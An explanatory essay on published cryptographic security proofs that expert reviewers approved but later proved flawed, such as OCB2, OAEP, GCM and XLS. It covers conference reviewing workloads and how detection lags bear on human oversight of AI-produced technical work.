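# What flawed expert-reviewed security proofs imply for overseeing AI in technical fields

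## What is a security proof, and who checks it before publication?

Cryptographers design methods for keeping messages secret and for showing who sent them. They back many of their designs with a security proof, an argument that anyone who breaks the system in a defined way could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard, such as finding the factors of a very large number. Other specialists review these proofs before a conference or journal publishes them, and standards bodies later adopt some of the systems. Some of the proofs were wrong despite this review. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives several examples, including the proof for OCB2, an encryption scheme that was published in 2004, entered an international standard in 2009 and was broken by practical attacks in 2018. Since specialists have approved wrong proofs in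 their own field, it is unclear how far anyone can rely on them to check technical work by AI systems.

Cryptography is a useful test case because later readers can settle whether the reviewers were wrong by checking whether a proof establishes its theorem. The decisions of a funding panel or a policy review can't be checked so definitively. The reviewers also worked under fairly favorable conditions, since they read papers by colleagues, in a notation they shared, on problems close to their own. Someone who has to judge AI work in a specialized field may have none of those advantages.

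### The parts of a security proof

Koblitz and Menezes, two mathematicians who have criticized the field's use of proofs since 2004, divide a security proof into four parts: a description of the system, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself.

The description has to cover every phase of the system, including how users generate keys and which checks they run on what they receive. Omissions tend to carry over into the argument. If the description reads "Bob sends Alice a number of the required form", the authors may assume he always does, even though a dishonest Bob could send something else and Alice never checks.

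The definitions fix what counts as an attack by specifying the attacker's goal, its computing power and how it can interact with the system. For encryption, a typical attacker gets time t and q queries, and wins if it can tell, with probability at least 1/2 + ε, which of two messages the sender encrypted. (A coin toss would give 1/2, so ε measures the attacker's advantage over guessing.) The theorem doesn't cover attackers outside the definition. For example, message authentication codes are short tags showing that nobody has altered a message. Their conventional security definition lets the attacker request tags but not submit guesses for checking. A designer working from that definition has no reason to ask whether the time a device takes to reject a guess reveals information, though in practice it can.

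The assumptions come next, for example that factoring is hard or that a certain function behaves as if its outputs were random. The last part contains the reduction, which turns a successful attacker into a solver of the hard problem. The reduction uses the attacker as a subroutine and does not depend on how the attacker works. If such an attacker existed, the hard problem would be easy. Experts believe that it is not easy, so they conclude that no such attacker exists. This conclusion depends on the assumptions. If somebody found a fast way to factor large numbers, every theorem that rests on the difficulty of factoring would still be true but would no longer protect anyone.

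Koblitz and Menezes add an ideal fifth stage, in which somebody translates the theorem into an accurate assurance for the system's users. They still value proofs, which in their view force designers to be precise, rule out whole classes of attack and sometimes reveal a weak spot when the reduction fails. They object partly to the word "proof", because outsiders think of the Pythagorean theorem and also assume that only a narrow elite can read a proof, so they neither doubt it nor read it. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument", because an educated person might at least try to question an argument.

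### A worked example: Full Domain Hash

A digital signature is a number that a sender attaches to a message and that anyone can check. Full Domain Hash is arguably the most basic scheme for producing one. It uses two functions. The first, f, shuffles the elements of a large set S. Anybody can compute f(x) from x, but only the signer, who holds a secret key, can feasibly run f backwards. The second, h, is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into an element of S. To sign a message m, the signer computes s = f⁻¹(h(m)). To check the signature, anyone computes f(s) and h(m) and accepts if

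f(s) = h(m).

The attacker is a forger who can request signatures on messages of its choice and wins if it then produces a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that nobody without the secret key can invert f, that is, take a random element y of S and find the x for which f(x) = y. The second, which cryptographers call the random oracle model, is that h behaves like a random function, so the only way to learn h(m) is to query h on m.

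Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway gave the reduction. Suppose a forger succeeds with probability ε and asks for the hashes of q messages along the way. Out of this forger one can build an inverter, a program that receives a target y and looks for the x behind it. The inverter runs the forger and plays the parts of both the hash function and the signer:

1. Before starting, it picks a number i between 1 and q at random.
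2. When the forger asks for the hash of any message except the i-th, the inverter chooses a random x′ and answers f(x′). The answer looks random, as it should. The inverter can also sign that message if the forger asks, because x′ is a valid signature on it.
3. When the forger asks for the hash of the i-th message, the inverter answers y.
4. If the forger ends by forging a signature s on the i-th message, then f(s) = y, and s is the x that the inverter wanted.

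If the forger picks some other message for its forgery, the run fails. Nothing in the answers reveals i, so the inverter's guess is right about once in q runs, and it succeeds with probability about ε/q. Repeating the procedure about q times makes up for this. Koblitz and Menezes therefore state the result in terms of time, saying that a forger that takes time t gives an inverter that takes time on the order of t × q.

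Suppose the best way to invert f takes 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any computer, and a determined forger can compute q = 2⁶⁰ hashes. Because of the factor of q, the theorem shows only that forging takes about 2¹²⁸ / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁶⁸ steps, rather than 2¹²⁸. Cryptographers call such a bound loose, and they call the factor lost in the reduction the tightness gap. In general, if an attacker with running time T and success probability ε yields a solver with time T′ and success probability ε′, the gap is T′ε / (Tε′). A reduction with a small gap is called tight.

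Jean-Sébastien Coron later improved the bound for the version of the scheme that uses RSA as f. His bound depends on the number of signatures the forger obtains instead of the number of hashes. This helps because a forger can compute hashes alone but needs the signer's cooperation for every signature. With 2³⁰ signatures, the guarantee in the example rises to 2⁹⁸ steps.

A theorem with a loose bound is still true, and quite possibly no forger can do better than invert f. But the theorem guarantees less than "provably secure" suggests. The remedy is to use larger keys, which make the scheme slower. Koblitz and Menezes report that standards bodies generally do not allow for tightness gaps when they recommend key sizes. People can therefore rely on a guarantee that nobody has proved, even when reviewers missed no mistakes.

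### What a flaw can mean

A proof flaw is a gap or false step that leaves the stated theorem unproved, whether or not anyone can attack the system. Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four outcomes that can follow when someone finds a flaw.

A flaw in a published security proof can have four outcomes. In the mildest, somebody repairs the proof or finds another proof of the same result, perhaps after a small change to the system. This happened with EMAC, a message authentication method, after the cryptographer Mridul Nandi and a co-author found a fallacy in its proof. In the second, only a weaker result survives, with stronger assumptions or a looser bound, as happened with the related method CBC-MAC. An equivalent for Full Domain Hash would be a true loss of q² where the paper had q. The difference may matter only in theory. In the third, nobody finds a satisfactory reduction, but a convincing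 informal argument still seems to rule out the same attacks. Users are then in roughly the same position as if there had never been a proof. In the fourth, a realistic attack shows that the theorem is false. This happened with the encryption method XLS, and its designers withdrew it.

A fatal flaw is one that nobody can repair because the stated theorem is false. This includes the fourth outcome and some cases of the second, since a theorem is false even if only its numbers are wrong. New attacks showed that the claimed bounds for two other schemes, LightMAC+ and COBRA, were incorrect. Koblitz and Menezes list these two separately from XLS, which they call completely insecure.

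When a flaw is first found, nobody may know which of the four it is. Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming the worst until somebody shows otherwise. They argue that researchers who reject new designs for lack of a proof cannot consistently dismiss holes in the proofs they accepted. The rule is demanding, since many flaws turn out to be repairable, but the opposite habit would leave users exposed while the experts are still unsure.

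### How a paper gets checked

Cryptographers publish mainly at conferences. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a non-profit, runs the three largest general ones, Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt. Its board selects the program chairs for each. A program committee of researchers reads the submissions, writes reports and decides which to accept. The committee members are volunteers who also have their own papers to write.

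The review period is short. According to IACR's *Eurocrypt 2026*, authors had to submit by 2 October 2025, could respond to reviews from 8 to 12 December, and learned the decision on 29 January 2026. Reviewers thus had at most 67 days before the authors' replies and 17 weeks in all. The committee selected 142 of 675 submissions (21%), according to the proceedings, *Advances in Cryptology* (2026). Submissions have more than tripled since 2014, when the conference received 197 and accepted 38, according to myhuiban's *Eurocrypt 2025*, an entry in an online conference directory.

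At three reports per paper, 675 submissions require roughly 2,000 reports. A hundred reviewers would each have to write about twenty, most of them within those 67 days, on top of their ordinary jobs. Crypto has a similar workload. Its 2025 committee chose 156 papers from 643 submissions, according to the publisher's description of that year's *Advances in Cryptology* (2025). These low acceptance rates are poor evidence of close checking, because committees also weigh novelty and interest, and a conference has a limited number of slots for talks.

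A rejected paper can go to the next conference, where new reviewers may start from nothing. *Crypto 2025*, a set of slides for IACR members by its then president (Abdalla, 2025), described a proposal to merge the three proceedings into one journal-style publication that would keep its reviewing records through the year. Supporters expected less repeated work and less randomness in outcomes. Abdalla also noted that a single process for more than 1,500 submissions a year would be hard to manage, and that authors would lose the chance of getting different reviewers.

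Reviewers also do not have to read everything. The Eurocrypt 2025 call for papers, as reproduced by myhuiban, allowed up to 27 pages for the main body plus supplementary material of any length, which reviewers did not have to read. The call required the core technical argument to be in the main body and left the supplement for loose ends and less innovative parts. But a proof can fail in a part that its authors thought routine, and Koblitz and Menezes observe that authors usually put the security proofs in the appendix. The smaller conference Selected Areas in Cryptography (SAC) counts appendices toward its 27-page limit, according to SAC's *Call for papers and submission instructions*, so authors cannot get around the limit by moving a proof to an appendix. SAC also does not require reviewers to read supplementary material.

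Some members of the Crypto 2025 committee were concerned that some papers were too long to check thoroughly by the deadline, according to minutes of a May 2025 board meeting (IACR, 2025). Opinions differed on whether conferences should require full verification or decide quickly and leave deeper analysis to journals. Bart Preneel, a director, argued for a strict rule of publishing only the part that the reviewers have read. Others preferred to leave the matter to each conference's chairs. Acceptance at a leading conference therefore does not by itself establish that anyone checked the whole proof. Journals may not check it either, since Koblitz and Menezes report that editors struggle to find referees willing to do the detailed work.

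Many papers reach readers before any of this happens, through the Cryptology ePrint Archive, IACR's preprint server. Its editors screen submissions but do not referee them. By Koblitz and Menezes's count, authors posted fewer than four papers a week there in 2002 and 24 a week by 2018. Cryptology ePrint Archive's *All papers in 2025* (2025) lists 2,337 papers, about 45 a week, and Cryptology ePrint Archive's *All papers in 2026* (2026) had reached 2,668 with the year unfinished. Open posting lets any specialist look for mistakes, but it also gives specialists far more papers to check.

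AI has begun to add to the number of submissions. According to minutes from October 2025 (IACR, 2025), the archive's editors had rejected half of the latest round of submissions because AI had produced them, and found such papers increasingly hard to recognize at a glance. The board discussed letting reviewers use language models to summarize papers and polish reports, while human experts would still do the final review. It also concluded that rules about a submission's quality are easier to enforce than rules about its origin. Enforcing quality rules still depends on reviewers' ability to judge quality.

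Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), are the last to consider a proof, often years after publication. By then the proof has a reputation, and a working group may reasonably assume that someone else has checked it. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, whom Koblitz and Menezes quote, has asked what protection the standardization process has against errors in such proofs. Bernstein himself found an error in a thirteen-year-old proof that Schnorr signatures, a common type of digital signature, are about as safe with many users as with one. He showed that a small addition to the scheme would restore the result, and the IETF made the addition mandatory. Koblitz and Menezes call the episode peculiar, because the known proofs for a single user are themselves very loose and the IETF had dealt with only a small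 part of the gap.

### Measuring a review

All of these stages are forms of expert review, in which specialists check a work before it is published, standardized or used. A few terms help compare them. The base rate is the share of works in a defined set that contain an error, before anyone examines a particular work. The catch rate is the chance that a review finds an error that is present. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. The residual error rate is the share of works passing review that are still wrong, which is the figure that matters to anyone relying on the result.

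Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Of 100 submitted proofs, let 20 be wrong, and let the reviewers have a catch rate of 50%, so that 10 wrong proofs get through. Let them also raise false alarms on 10% of the 80 sound proofs and reject those, so that 72 sound ones get through. The residual error rate is then 10 out of 82, or about 12%. In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and a share a of sound works that draw a false alarm, it is

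b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − a)].

If the catch rate rises to 90%, the residual error rate falls below 3%. The same happens if the reviewers stay as they were but the authors become more careful, so that only 5 proofs in 100 are wrong before review. A low residual error rate therefore doesn't show that the reviewers are good. This matters when the author changes, because a 50% catch rate that was tolerable with careful human authors may not be tolerable with an AI system that makes more mistakes, or different ones.

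Scalable oversight usually refers to methods meant to help people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided, for instance by having a second AI system point out possible errors. Such a method has to help experts catch more real errors per hour. False alarms are a serious drawback, because an expert may need as long to dismiss a mistaken objection to a proof as to confirm a sound one.

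## Which published security proofs turned out to be wrong, and how long did it take to notice?

Koblitz and Menezes list ten of the most notable security proofs whose flaws reviewers missed, all for systems that have mattered in practice. The table uses the years they give and shows the detection lag for each case, which is the time between the publication of the proof and the publication of its flaw.

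| System | Proof appeared | Flaw appeared | Lag (years) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP, padding for public-key encryption | Eurocrypt 1994 | 2002 | 8 | New proof for the RSA version, with a looser bound |
| Full Domain Hash and related signatures | Eurocrypt 2002 | 2012 | 10 | Theorem true only under an extra condition |
| Boneh–Franklin identity-based encryption | SIAM Journal on Computing 2003 | 2005 | 2 | New proof, with a looser bound |
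| GCM, authenticated encryption | Indocrypt 2004 | 2012 | 8 | New proof, with a weaker bound |
| HMQV, key agreement | Crypto 2005 | 2007 | 2 | Extra check for some versions; extent of the flaw in dispute |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC, message authentication | Crypto 2005 and ICALP 2006 | 2016 | 11 (from 2005) | Looser bound for CBC-MAC, full repair for EMAC |
| Triple encryption | Eurocrypt 2006 | 2009 | 3 | New proof |
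| XLS, encryption of odd-length messages | FSE 2007 | 2014 | 7 | Theorem false; authors withdrew the system |
| XCB, disk encryption | SAC 2007 | 2015 | 8 | Theorem false |
| Ideal cipher built from a random function | Crypto 2008 | 2011 | 3 | Proof for a longer construction, with a loose bound |

The errors went unnoticed for 2 to 11 years, with a median of 7.5. Seven of the ten proofs appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt. (The table shows six because Koblitz and Menezes cite the journal version of the Boneh–Franklin paper, which first appeared at Crypto 2001.) The authors were experienced. Rogaway, who with Bellare gave the reduction for Full Domain Hash, coauthored four of the ten proofs. His systems were prominent and closely studied, so his share of the list may reflect scrutiny more than carelessness. In the paper with the flawed proof for triple encryption, Bellare and Rogaway also warned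 that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable".

The Full Domain Hash row is unusual because the flawed theorem was about the limits of what could be proved. Coron had argued that every reduction must lose a factor equal to the number of signatures. Kakvi and Kiltz showed that his argument needs a condition that RSA does not meet in practice, and they found a tight proof based on a stronger assumption. The error put no users at risk, but for ten years it gave researchers a reason not to look for a better proof.

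The years in the table usually mark a formal paper, but word of a flaw can spread earlier. Koblitz and Menezes write that the OAEP error went unnoticed for seven years, not eight. *Another Look at XCB* (Chakraborty, Hernandez-Jimenez and Sarkar, 2013) criticized XCB two years before the paper in the table. The critique of HMQV was public in 2005. The table understates the lag for Boneh–Franklin, since four years passed between the conference paper and the discovery. These four corrections lower the median lag to 6.5 years.

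The table includes only errors that someone has found, and nobody has counted how many comparable proofs from the same years held up, so it can't give an error rate. It may also understate how long errors take to find. If some proofs from before 2008 have flaws that are still undiscovered, those flaws have already lasted longer than any lag in the table, and the typical lag would be longer than the median suggests. Recent proofs will also look more reliable than they are, because a flaw in a 2020 proof that takes eleven years to find will not surface until 2031.

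### Four of the cases

Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is an authenticated encryption scheme, which hides a message and also reveals tampering. It feeds a series of counter values into a cipher and uses the outputs to mask the message. A message's first counter value is derived from a nonce, a number the sender uses only once. Two messages that reach the same counter value share part of their mask, so the proof has to bound the probability of such a collision. *Breaking and Repairing GCM Security Proofs* (Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu, 2012) showed that the designers' lemma about these collisions was false and that the proofs of both secrecy and authenticity depended on it. The paper then proved new, weaker bounds, with a better one for nonces of exactly 96 bits.

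Much of the loss in GCM's security bound came from the method of proof. The repaired general bound contained a constant of 2²², about four million. *GCM Security Bounds Reconsidered* (Niwa, Ohashi and colleagues, 2015) showed that this constant could not fall below about 2¹⁹·⁷⁴ as long as the proof added up the collision probabilities. A different argument cut it to 32 without any change to the scheme. For three years, the best published guarantee had been up to 130,000 times weaker than necessary.

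In identity-based encryption, any string, such as an email address, can serve as a public key, and a central authority issues the matching private key. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin designed the first practical scheme. Their security proof uses a reduction that must answer an attacker's requests to decrypt messages sent to various identities. When the reduction lacks the private key, it alters the ciphertext, submits it for decryption under a simpler scheme and passes on the reply. Boneh and Franklin argued that the alteration leaves the message unchanged. In *Boneh-Franklin Identity Based Encryption Revisited* (2005), Galindo pointed out that the simpler scheme also checks ciphertexts for tampering, so it would reject the altered one almost every time. He repaired the proof without changing the scheme. His reduction guesses in advance which identity the attacker will target and can compute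 the private keys for all the others.

Galindo calls the new bound "a bit worse". The original reduction lost a factor of roughly q²d, where q is the number of hashes the attacker computes and d is the number of decryptions it obtains. The repaired one loses about q³. With 2⁶⁰ hashes and 2³⁰ decryptions, the loss grows from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁸⁰. If the underlying problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve, neither theorem guarantees anything at that scale, so users lost little real assurance because of the flaw. Galindo also found the same false step in several other papers. Chen (2010), in *A Reflection on the Security Proofs of Boneh-Franklin Identity-Based Encryption*, reported lapses in Galindo's repair and in two later proofs, but withdrew the report five months after posting it, so that claim carries little weight.

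HMQV lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. It is a variant of MQV, which several standards bodies had adopted and the US National Security Agency had chosen to protect government information. Krawczyk (2005), in *HMQV*, argued that MQV fell short of its security goals and offered HMQV with a proof. He also dropped a check on the numbers each party receives, because the proof seemed to hold without it. Menezes (2005), in *Another look at HMQV*, replied on 30 June, about six weeks before Crypto 2005 opened, with attacks that recover a victim's long-term private key. Menezes had helped design MQV, so he had the expertise and a motive to read the paper closely.

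Krawczyk answered within a week, in a new preface. He agreed that one lemma relied on the unstated assumption that the received numbers passed the check, and that users need the check in the one-message version of the protocol and wherever temporary secrets might leak. He denied that the core protocol needs it and called Menezes's criticism of the main signature proof incorrect. Menezes still described the HMQV protocols as insecure in the 2007 journal version of his paper. He also coauthored the list of ten, so its HMQV entry comes from one side of a dispute, but both sides accept that at least one published proof was flawed.

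XLS extends a cipher that handles only whole blocks of data to messages of other lengths, without making the ciphertext any longer. *How to Enrich the Message Space of a Cipher* (Ristenpart and Rogaway, 2007) gave a proof that XLS is a strong pseudorandom permutation, meaning that an attacker who can request encryptions and decryptions cannot feasibly tell it from a random shuffling of all possible messages. Seven years later, *XLS is Not a Strong Pseudorandom Permutation* (Nandi, 2014) described an attack that makes this distinction with three requests and an advantage of about 1/2. Nandi also found a similar attack, with an advantage of at least 1/4, against every variant that replaces the part of the design that mixes the data.

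By then, at least six entries in CAESAR, an international competition for authenticated encryption schemes, used XLS. Each team had a reason to look at the proof, as did Nandi, whose 2008 paper, *A Generic Method to Extend Message Space of a Strong Pseudorandom Permutation*, had offered an alternative to XLS that required less computation. Six years later, Nandi discovered that XLS was insecure.

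The blog post *study group attack on xls* (2014), from a group of cryptographers who discussed the attack, described the proof as "relatively easy to follow", even though the writer knew that the theorem was false. The post also noted that Nandi had not identified an incorrect step. Ristenpart and Rogaway later published a retraction notice that identified the flaw. A reader can evidently follow a clear proof from start to finish without seeing where it fails, even when they already have a counterexample.

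### Attacks and lost guarantees

In three of the ten cases (HMQV, XLS and XCB), researchers found an attack on the system itself as well as a flaw in the proof, though the attacks varied in severity. Krawczyk accepts the HMQV attacks only for certain versions and conditions. The attack on XLS distinguishes it from a random shuffling, which refutes the theorem but does not by itself reveal a message. XCB had meanwhile become part of an IEEE disk-encryption standard. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the standard also introduced a serious typographical error, so decryption implemented exactly as written does not undo the encryption.

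GCM falls in between. Iwata and colleagues built an attack that contradicts the main part of the secrecy proof, but its chance of success is too small to pose a practical danger. The papers that exposed the other six flaws showed no practical way to break the systems. In five of these cases, the flaw removed or weakened a guarantee. In the sixth, Full Domain Hash, the flawed theorem had wrongly ruled out a better guarantee.

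Some security guarantees fail even though the proof is correct. A blind signature lets someone sign a message without seeing it, and the security of one type depended on a certain problem being hard to solve. In 2021 Benhamouda and colleagues found a fast way to solve it. The theorem remained true, so checking the proof's steps would not have exposed the danger. Koblitz and Menezes therefore discuss the case under assumptions, separately from fallacious proofs.

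### A few people found many of the flaws

Beyond the table, Koblitz and Menezes list 35 more kinds of system with flawed proofs, from digital signatures and searchable encryption to methods for hiding which parts of memory a program reads. Some entries cover several papers. For direct anonymous attestation, which lets a security chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is, they cite five papers with proofs and four that exposed flaws. Manufacturers had sold more than 500 million of the chips.

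Some of the flaws came to light because somebody went back over old proofs. In 2005 Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock, in *Errors in Computational Complexity Proofs for Protocols*, reported new flaws in the proofs of four published designs for key exchange and authentication, which were between two and seven years old:

- A protocol by Boyd and González Nieto lets a group agree on a key. Its proof assumed a world that contained only the members of the group, and so never considered an attacker who controls an outsider. Other researchers had cited the protocol widely and used it as a benchmark.
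- A protocol by Jakobsson and Pointcheval failed against a similar attack, although its security model allowed attackers to take over other users.
- The proof for a protocol by Wong and Chan was only a sketch. It never showed how to answer the attacker's requests, which a reduction has to do.
- Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk had published a component for authenticating messages. Their proof did not adequately deal with attackers who learn the temporary secrets of a session. Proofs for protocols that used the component failed with it.

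Boyd was correcting his own work in the first case. Choo and colleagues also suggested changes to the protocols but did not prove the changed versions secure. They chose these four designs as case studies of error, so the fact that all four proofs were flawed does not show how common flaws are in proofs generally.

Nandi, of the Indian Statistical Institute, has found the most flawed proofs. Koblitz and Menezes list 13 systems whose proofs contained fallacies found by Nandi and various coauthors, and they report the outcome for ten. Four of those ten security claims held once the proof was corrected or replaced. The claims for CBC-MAC and the encryption scheme POEx held only in a weaker form, and POEx now relies on a stronger kind of hash function, of which its authors gave no practical example. The other four claims, for LightMAC+, COBRA, XLS and PAE, were false, and PAE turned out to be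 as insecure as XLS.

This record makes it hard to believe that errors are rare and reviewers thorough. One researcher and his collaborators found more than a dozen flaws that referees and later readers had missed, which suggests that anyone with the right skills who took the time could have found many of them. It also suggests that whether a flaw is caught depends heavily on who reads the proof. A program committee may miss flaws that someone with experience its members lack would see.

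However, the record doesn't show that other areas are equally bad. Most of Nandi's discoveries concern ciphers, message authentication and related systems. He also designs such systems, so he presumably knows which arguments tend to fail and can choose which proofs to check. If every area had someone like him, the list of flawed proofs might be much longer, or his area might turn out to be unusually prone to error. We can't tell which from the published cases, because researchers rarely publish a paper when they check a proof and find nothing wrong.

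The people who found these errors often had a personal reason to look. Menezes was defending a design of his own, Nandi had proposed a rival to XLS, and Boyd was re-examining a protocol he had coauthored. Ordinary reviewers have weaker motives. Koblitz and Menezes observe that researchers get recognition for writing papers, not for reviewing them, so most would rather spend the time on their own work. People who find errors also make mistakes. In a list of their own errata, Koblitz and Menezes withdraw a claim that the designers of the US government's signature standard could easily have changed it to allow a proof.

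### Flaws found since 2019

Expert readers have kept finding errors in refereed proofs. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron found gaps in two analyses of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. One of the analyses was a set of hand-written proofs. Their attack could mislead a client about whom it was communicating with. In 2020 Nandi refuted the security bound for SoKAC21, a construction whose proof had appeared at Crypto a year earlier. In 2021 Agrawal and colleagues broke an encryption scheme that controls access by users' attributes, eight years after its proof appeared at a conference. Researchers also found flaws in the proofs of Dilithium and SPHINCS+, two signature schemes that the US government standardized in 2024.

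A repaired proof can fail as well. In 2015, Chakraborty and colleagues broke XCB for messages that do not fill whole blocks and published a new proof for messages that do. In 2024, Amit Singh Bhati and colleagues showed that XCB is insecure for those messages too. Chakraborty and colleagues were specialists who had just found serious errors in the original proof, but they still missed a fatal one.

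Proofs of how closely the sum of two public random permutations resembles a random function have been corrected several times. Gunsing, Bhaumik and colleagues, who re-examined the series in 2023, recount that a 2010 paper claimed to prove security up to 2n/3 bits, where n is the block size. Five years later, Mennink and Preneel found a serious flaw in that proof and proved a slightly lower figure, 2n/3 − log₂ n. Bhattacharya and Nandi published a proof of the full n bits in 2018.

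OCB3's proof passed many checks before researchers reported a flaw in it. OCB3 is the successor to OCB2, which had failed despite its own proof. It appeared in 2011, became an internet specification in 2014 and entered the final portfolio of the CAESAR competition in 2019. A journal article with the proof followed in 2021. Two years later, in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, Liénardy and Lafitte (2023) reported that the proof relies on a condition that the theorem does not state. A lemma holds only if the attacker never makes a certain internal value zero, but nonces shorter than six bits can make it zero. The flaw was reported twelve years after OCB3 appeared, a longer lag than any in the table.

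The guarantee does not hold when this condition is violated. According to the theorem, an attacker who makes a single request should have an advantage of at most about 2⁻¹²¹, but Liénardy and Lafitte found one with an advantage of 1/8. In the worst case, an attacker could read and forge messages until the user changes the key. Few users are likely to be affected, because software normally measures nonces in whole bytes, so only an empty nonce would be short enough. Several implementations require longer nonces, but the widely used library Bouncy Castle enforced only the maximum length, as the specification allows.

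In a footnote in their papers, the designers recommended nonces of 1 to 15 bytes, or a fixed length such as 12 bytes. Either would have prevented the problem, but they presented this as practical advice, and the internet specification set no minimum. The simplest fix that Liénardy and Lafitte propose is to require nonces of at least six bits.

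## What kinds of error got past the reviewers, and why?

The unstated condition that Liénardy and Lafitte found in OCB3's proof put few users at risk, but similar oversights elsewhere did much more damage. Five published proofs, all by prominent cryptographers, show how an argument can fail when most of its steps are correct. The proofs for OCB2, OAEP and a method of checking RSA signatures in bulk did not establish what their authors claimed. The theorems about Bluetooth and the message authentication method HMAC were true, but people drew conclusions from them that did not follow.

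### OCB2: a lemma used outside its conditions

OCB2 cuts a message into blocks, encrypts them with a standard cipher and adds a tag that reveals tampering. It gives each block a secret mask that depends on the nonce and the block's position, and applies the mask in one of two ways. XEX applies it before and after the cipher. XE applies it only before, which saves a step but gives weaker protection. OCB2 uses XE for the last block and the tag, where the receiver never has to run the cipher backwards, and XEX everywhere else.

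Minematsu's slides *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* (2018) lay out the three steps of Rogaway's 2004 proof. Rogaway first described OCB2 as a procedure that calls a single component, XEX*, which has two modes, XE and XEX. He then proved a lemma that XEX* behaves like an ideal component as long as its user never runs XE backwards and never uses both modes with the same nonce and position. Finally, he showed that OCB2 would be secure if the component were ideal. Together, the steps prove that OCB2 is secure, provided that it always follows the lemma's two rules.

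OCB2 follows these rules as long as it only encrypts. But a receiver also has to process messages that an attacker has altered, and which block is last depends on the message's length. The same position can therefore call for XEX in one message and XE in another, which breaks the second rule. The lemma does not cover that case, and the component is not secure in it.

To notice this, a reader would have had to list every call to the component, in both encryption and decryption and for messages of different lengths, and check the list against the rules. This takes more patience than mathematical skill. Readers had little reason to try, because Rogaway mentioned this step only in a sentence about the intuition behind it. The definition of a forgery also made the problem harder to see. Under that definition, the attacker submits a forgery at the end and somebody outside the experiment decides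 whether it succeeds, so the proof did not track the receiver's decryption.

Inoue and Minematsu (2018) write in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that researchers had studied the scheme extensively and widely believed it secure because of its proofs. The two found a gap in those proofs while rereading them for educational purposes and looking for possible improvements. They thought the gap was tiny and tried several times to repair it before they realized that the scheme was broken. Their first report showed that an attacker could forge messages but not read them. Within three weeks, other researchers had shown how to read them too. The proof works if the scheme also uses XEX for the last block, which adds one operation that takes very little computation.

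### OAEP: one name for two definitions

OAEP prepares a message for encryption with a trapdoor permutation, a function that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly invert. The function f in Full Domain Hash is of this kind, and RSA is the usual choice. Bellare and Rogaway proposed OAEP in 1994, and the RSA version became an industry standard. Its users wanted security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, which means that an attacker holding a target ciphertext should learn nothing about its message, even if the attacker can have any other ciphertext decrypted. Under a weaker notion of security, the attacker can have ciphertexts decrypted only before seeing the target.

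In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup followed the published argument from paper to paper and found no proof of the stronger kind of security. Bellare and Rogaway had proved that OAEP was "plaintext aware", which means roughly that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. They claimed without proof that this property implied security against chosen-ciphertext attack. In 1998 they and two colleagues gave a more demanding definition of plaintext awareness and proved that it implies the stronger security. They also called OAEP plaintext aware, without making clear which definition they meant. Both proofs were valid, but nobody had shown that OAEP met the new definition or that meeting the old one was enough.

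The gap was a real obstacle, because the reduction has to decrypt messages for the attacker without the secret key. It does this using the hashes the attacker computes. Anyone who builds a valid ciphertext from scratch has to compute certain hashes, and those hashes reveal the message. But someone else built the target ciphertext, so the reduction has no record of the hashes behind it and may be unable to decrypt a new ciphertext that the attacker derives from the target. Giving the reduction the missing hashes would not help, since anyone who knows them already has the solution the reduction is supposed to extract from the attacker. Shoup traces the error to a failure to distinguish the attacker's hash computations from those made in creating the target.

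Shoup then showed that no standard reduction could close the gap. He constructed a hypothetical setting in which f is hard to invert but OAEP is still insecure. Standard reductions don't depend on how f works internally, so one that proved OAEP secure would have to work in that setting too, which is impossible. The general theorem therefore needed more than its stated assumption that f is hard to invert.

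The result still holds for RSA. In *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot recover even a certain part of the input to f. This is a stronger assumption in general, because part of an input might be easier to find than the whole. With RSA, finding that part is equivalent to finding the whole, so the usual assumption is enough. Shoup, who had already found a proof for one special case of RSA, wrote that RSA-OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

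The rescued theorem is loose. OAEP uses two hash functions, and the solver's running time grows with the product of the number of hashes the attacker computes with each. If the attacker computes 2⁶⁰ hashes with each function, the solver has to evaluate f about 2¹²⁰ times, and its chance of success is only about 1/2⁶¹ of the attacker's advantage. Shoup proposed a slightly different scheme, OAEP+, that works with any trapdoor permutation and has a complete proof with a tighter bound.

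A reader could have found the flaw in OAEP's proof by asking where the authors had proved each implication and which definition they had used. Checking the individual proofs would not have revealed it, because the flaw was that a necessary proof did not exist.

### RSA screening: an input the proof left out

Bellare, Garay and Rabin, in *Fast Batch Verification for Modular Exponentiation and Digital Signatures*, proposed a quick way to check many RSA signatures at once. In Full Domain Hash with RSA, a signature s on a message M is valid if sᵉ = h(M) modulo n, where the numbers e and n are public. Instead of checking this for each of k signatures, the receiver multiplies them together and checks whether

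(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)ᵉ = h(M₁) × h(M₂) × … × h(Mₖ) modulo n.

This takes one expensive calculation instead of k. The paper calls the test screening because it is meant to establish only that the signer has at some time signed every message in the batch. Individual signatures may still be invalid. The paper suggests that this may be enough for a shop that accepts electronic coins and needs to know only that they are genuine.

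Under the definition in the 1998 paper, an attacker wins if a batch passes the test although it contains a message that the signer never signed. The definition allows repeated messages, but Koblitz and Menezes explain that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that all the messages are different. Without that assumption the theorem is false, because a batch with repeated messages can pass even though it contains an unsigned one. By 1999, other researchers had published an attack and a repair that adds a further test.

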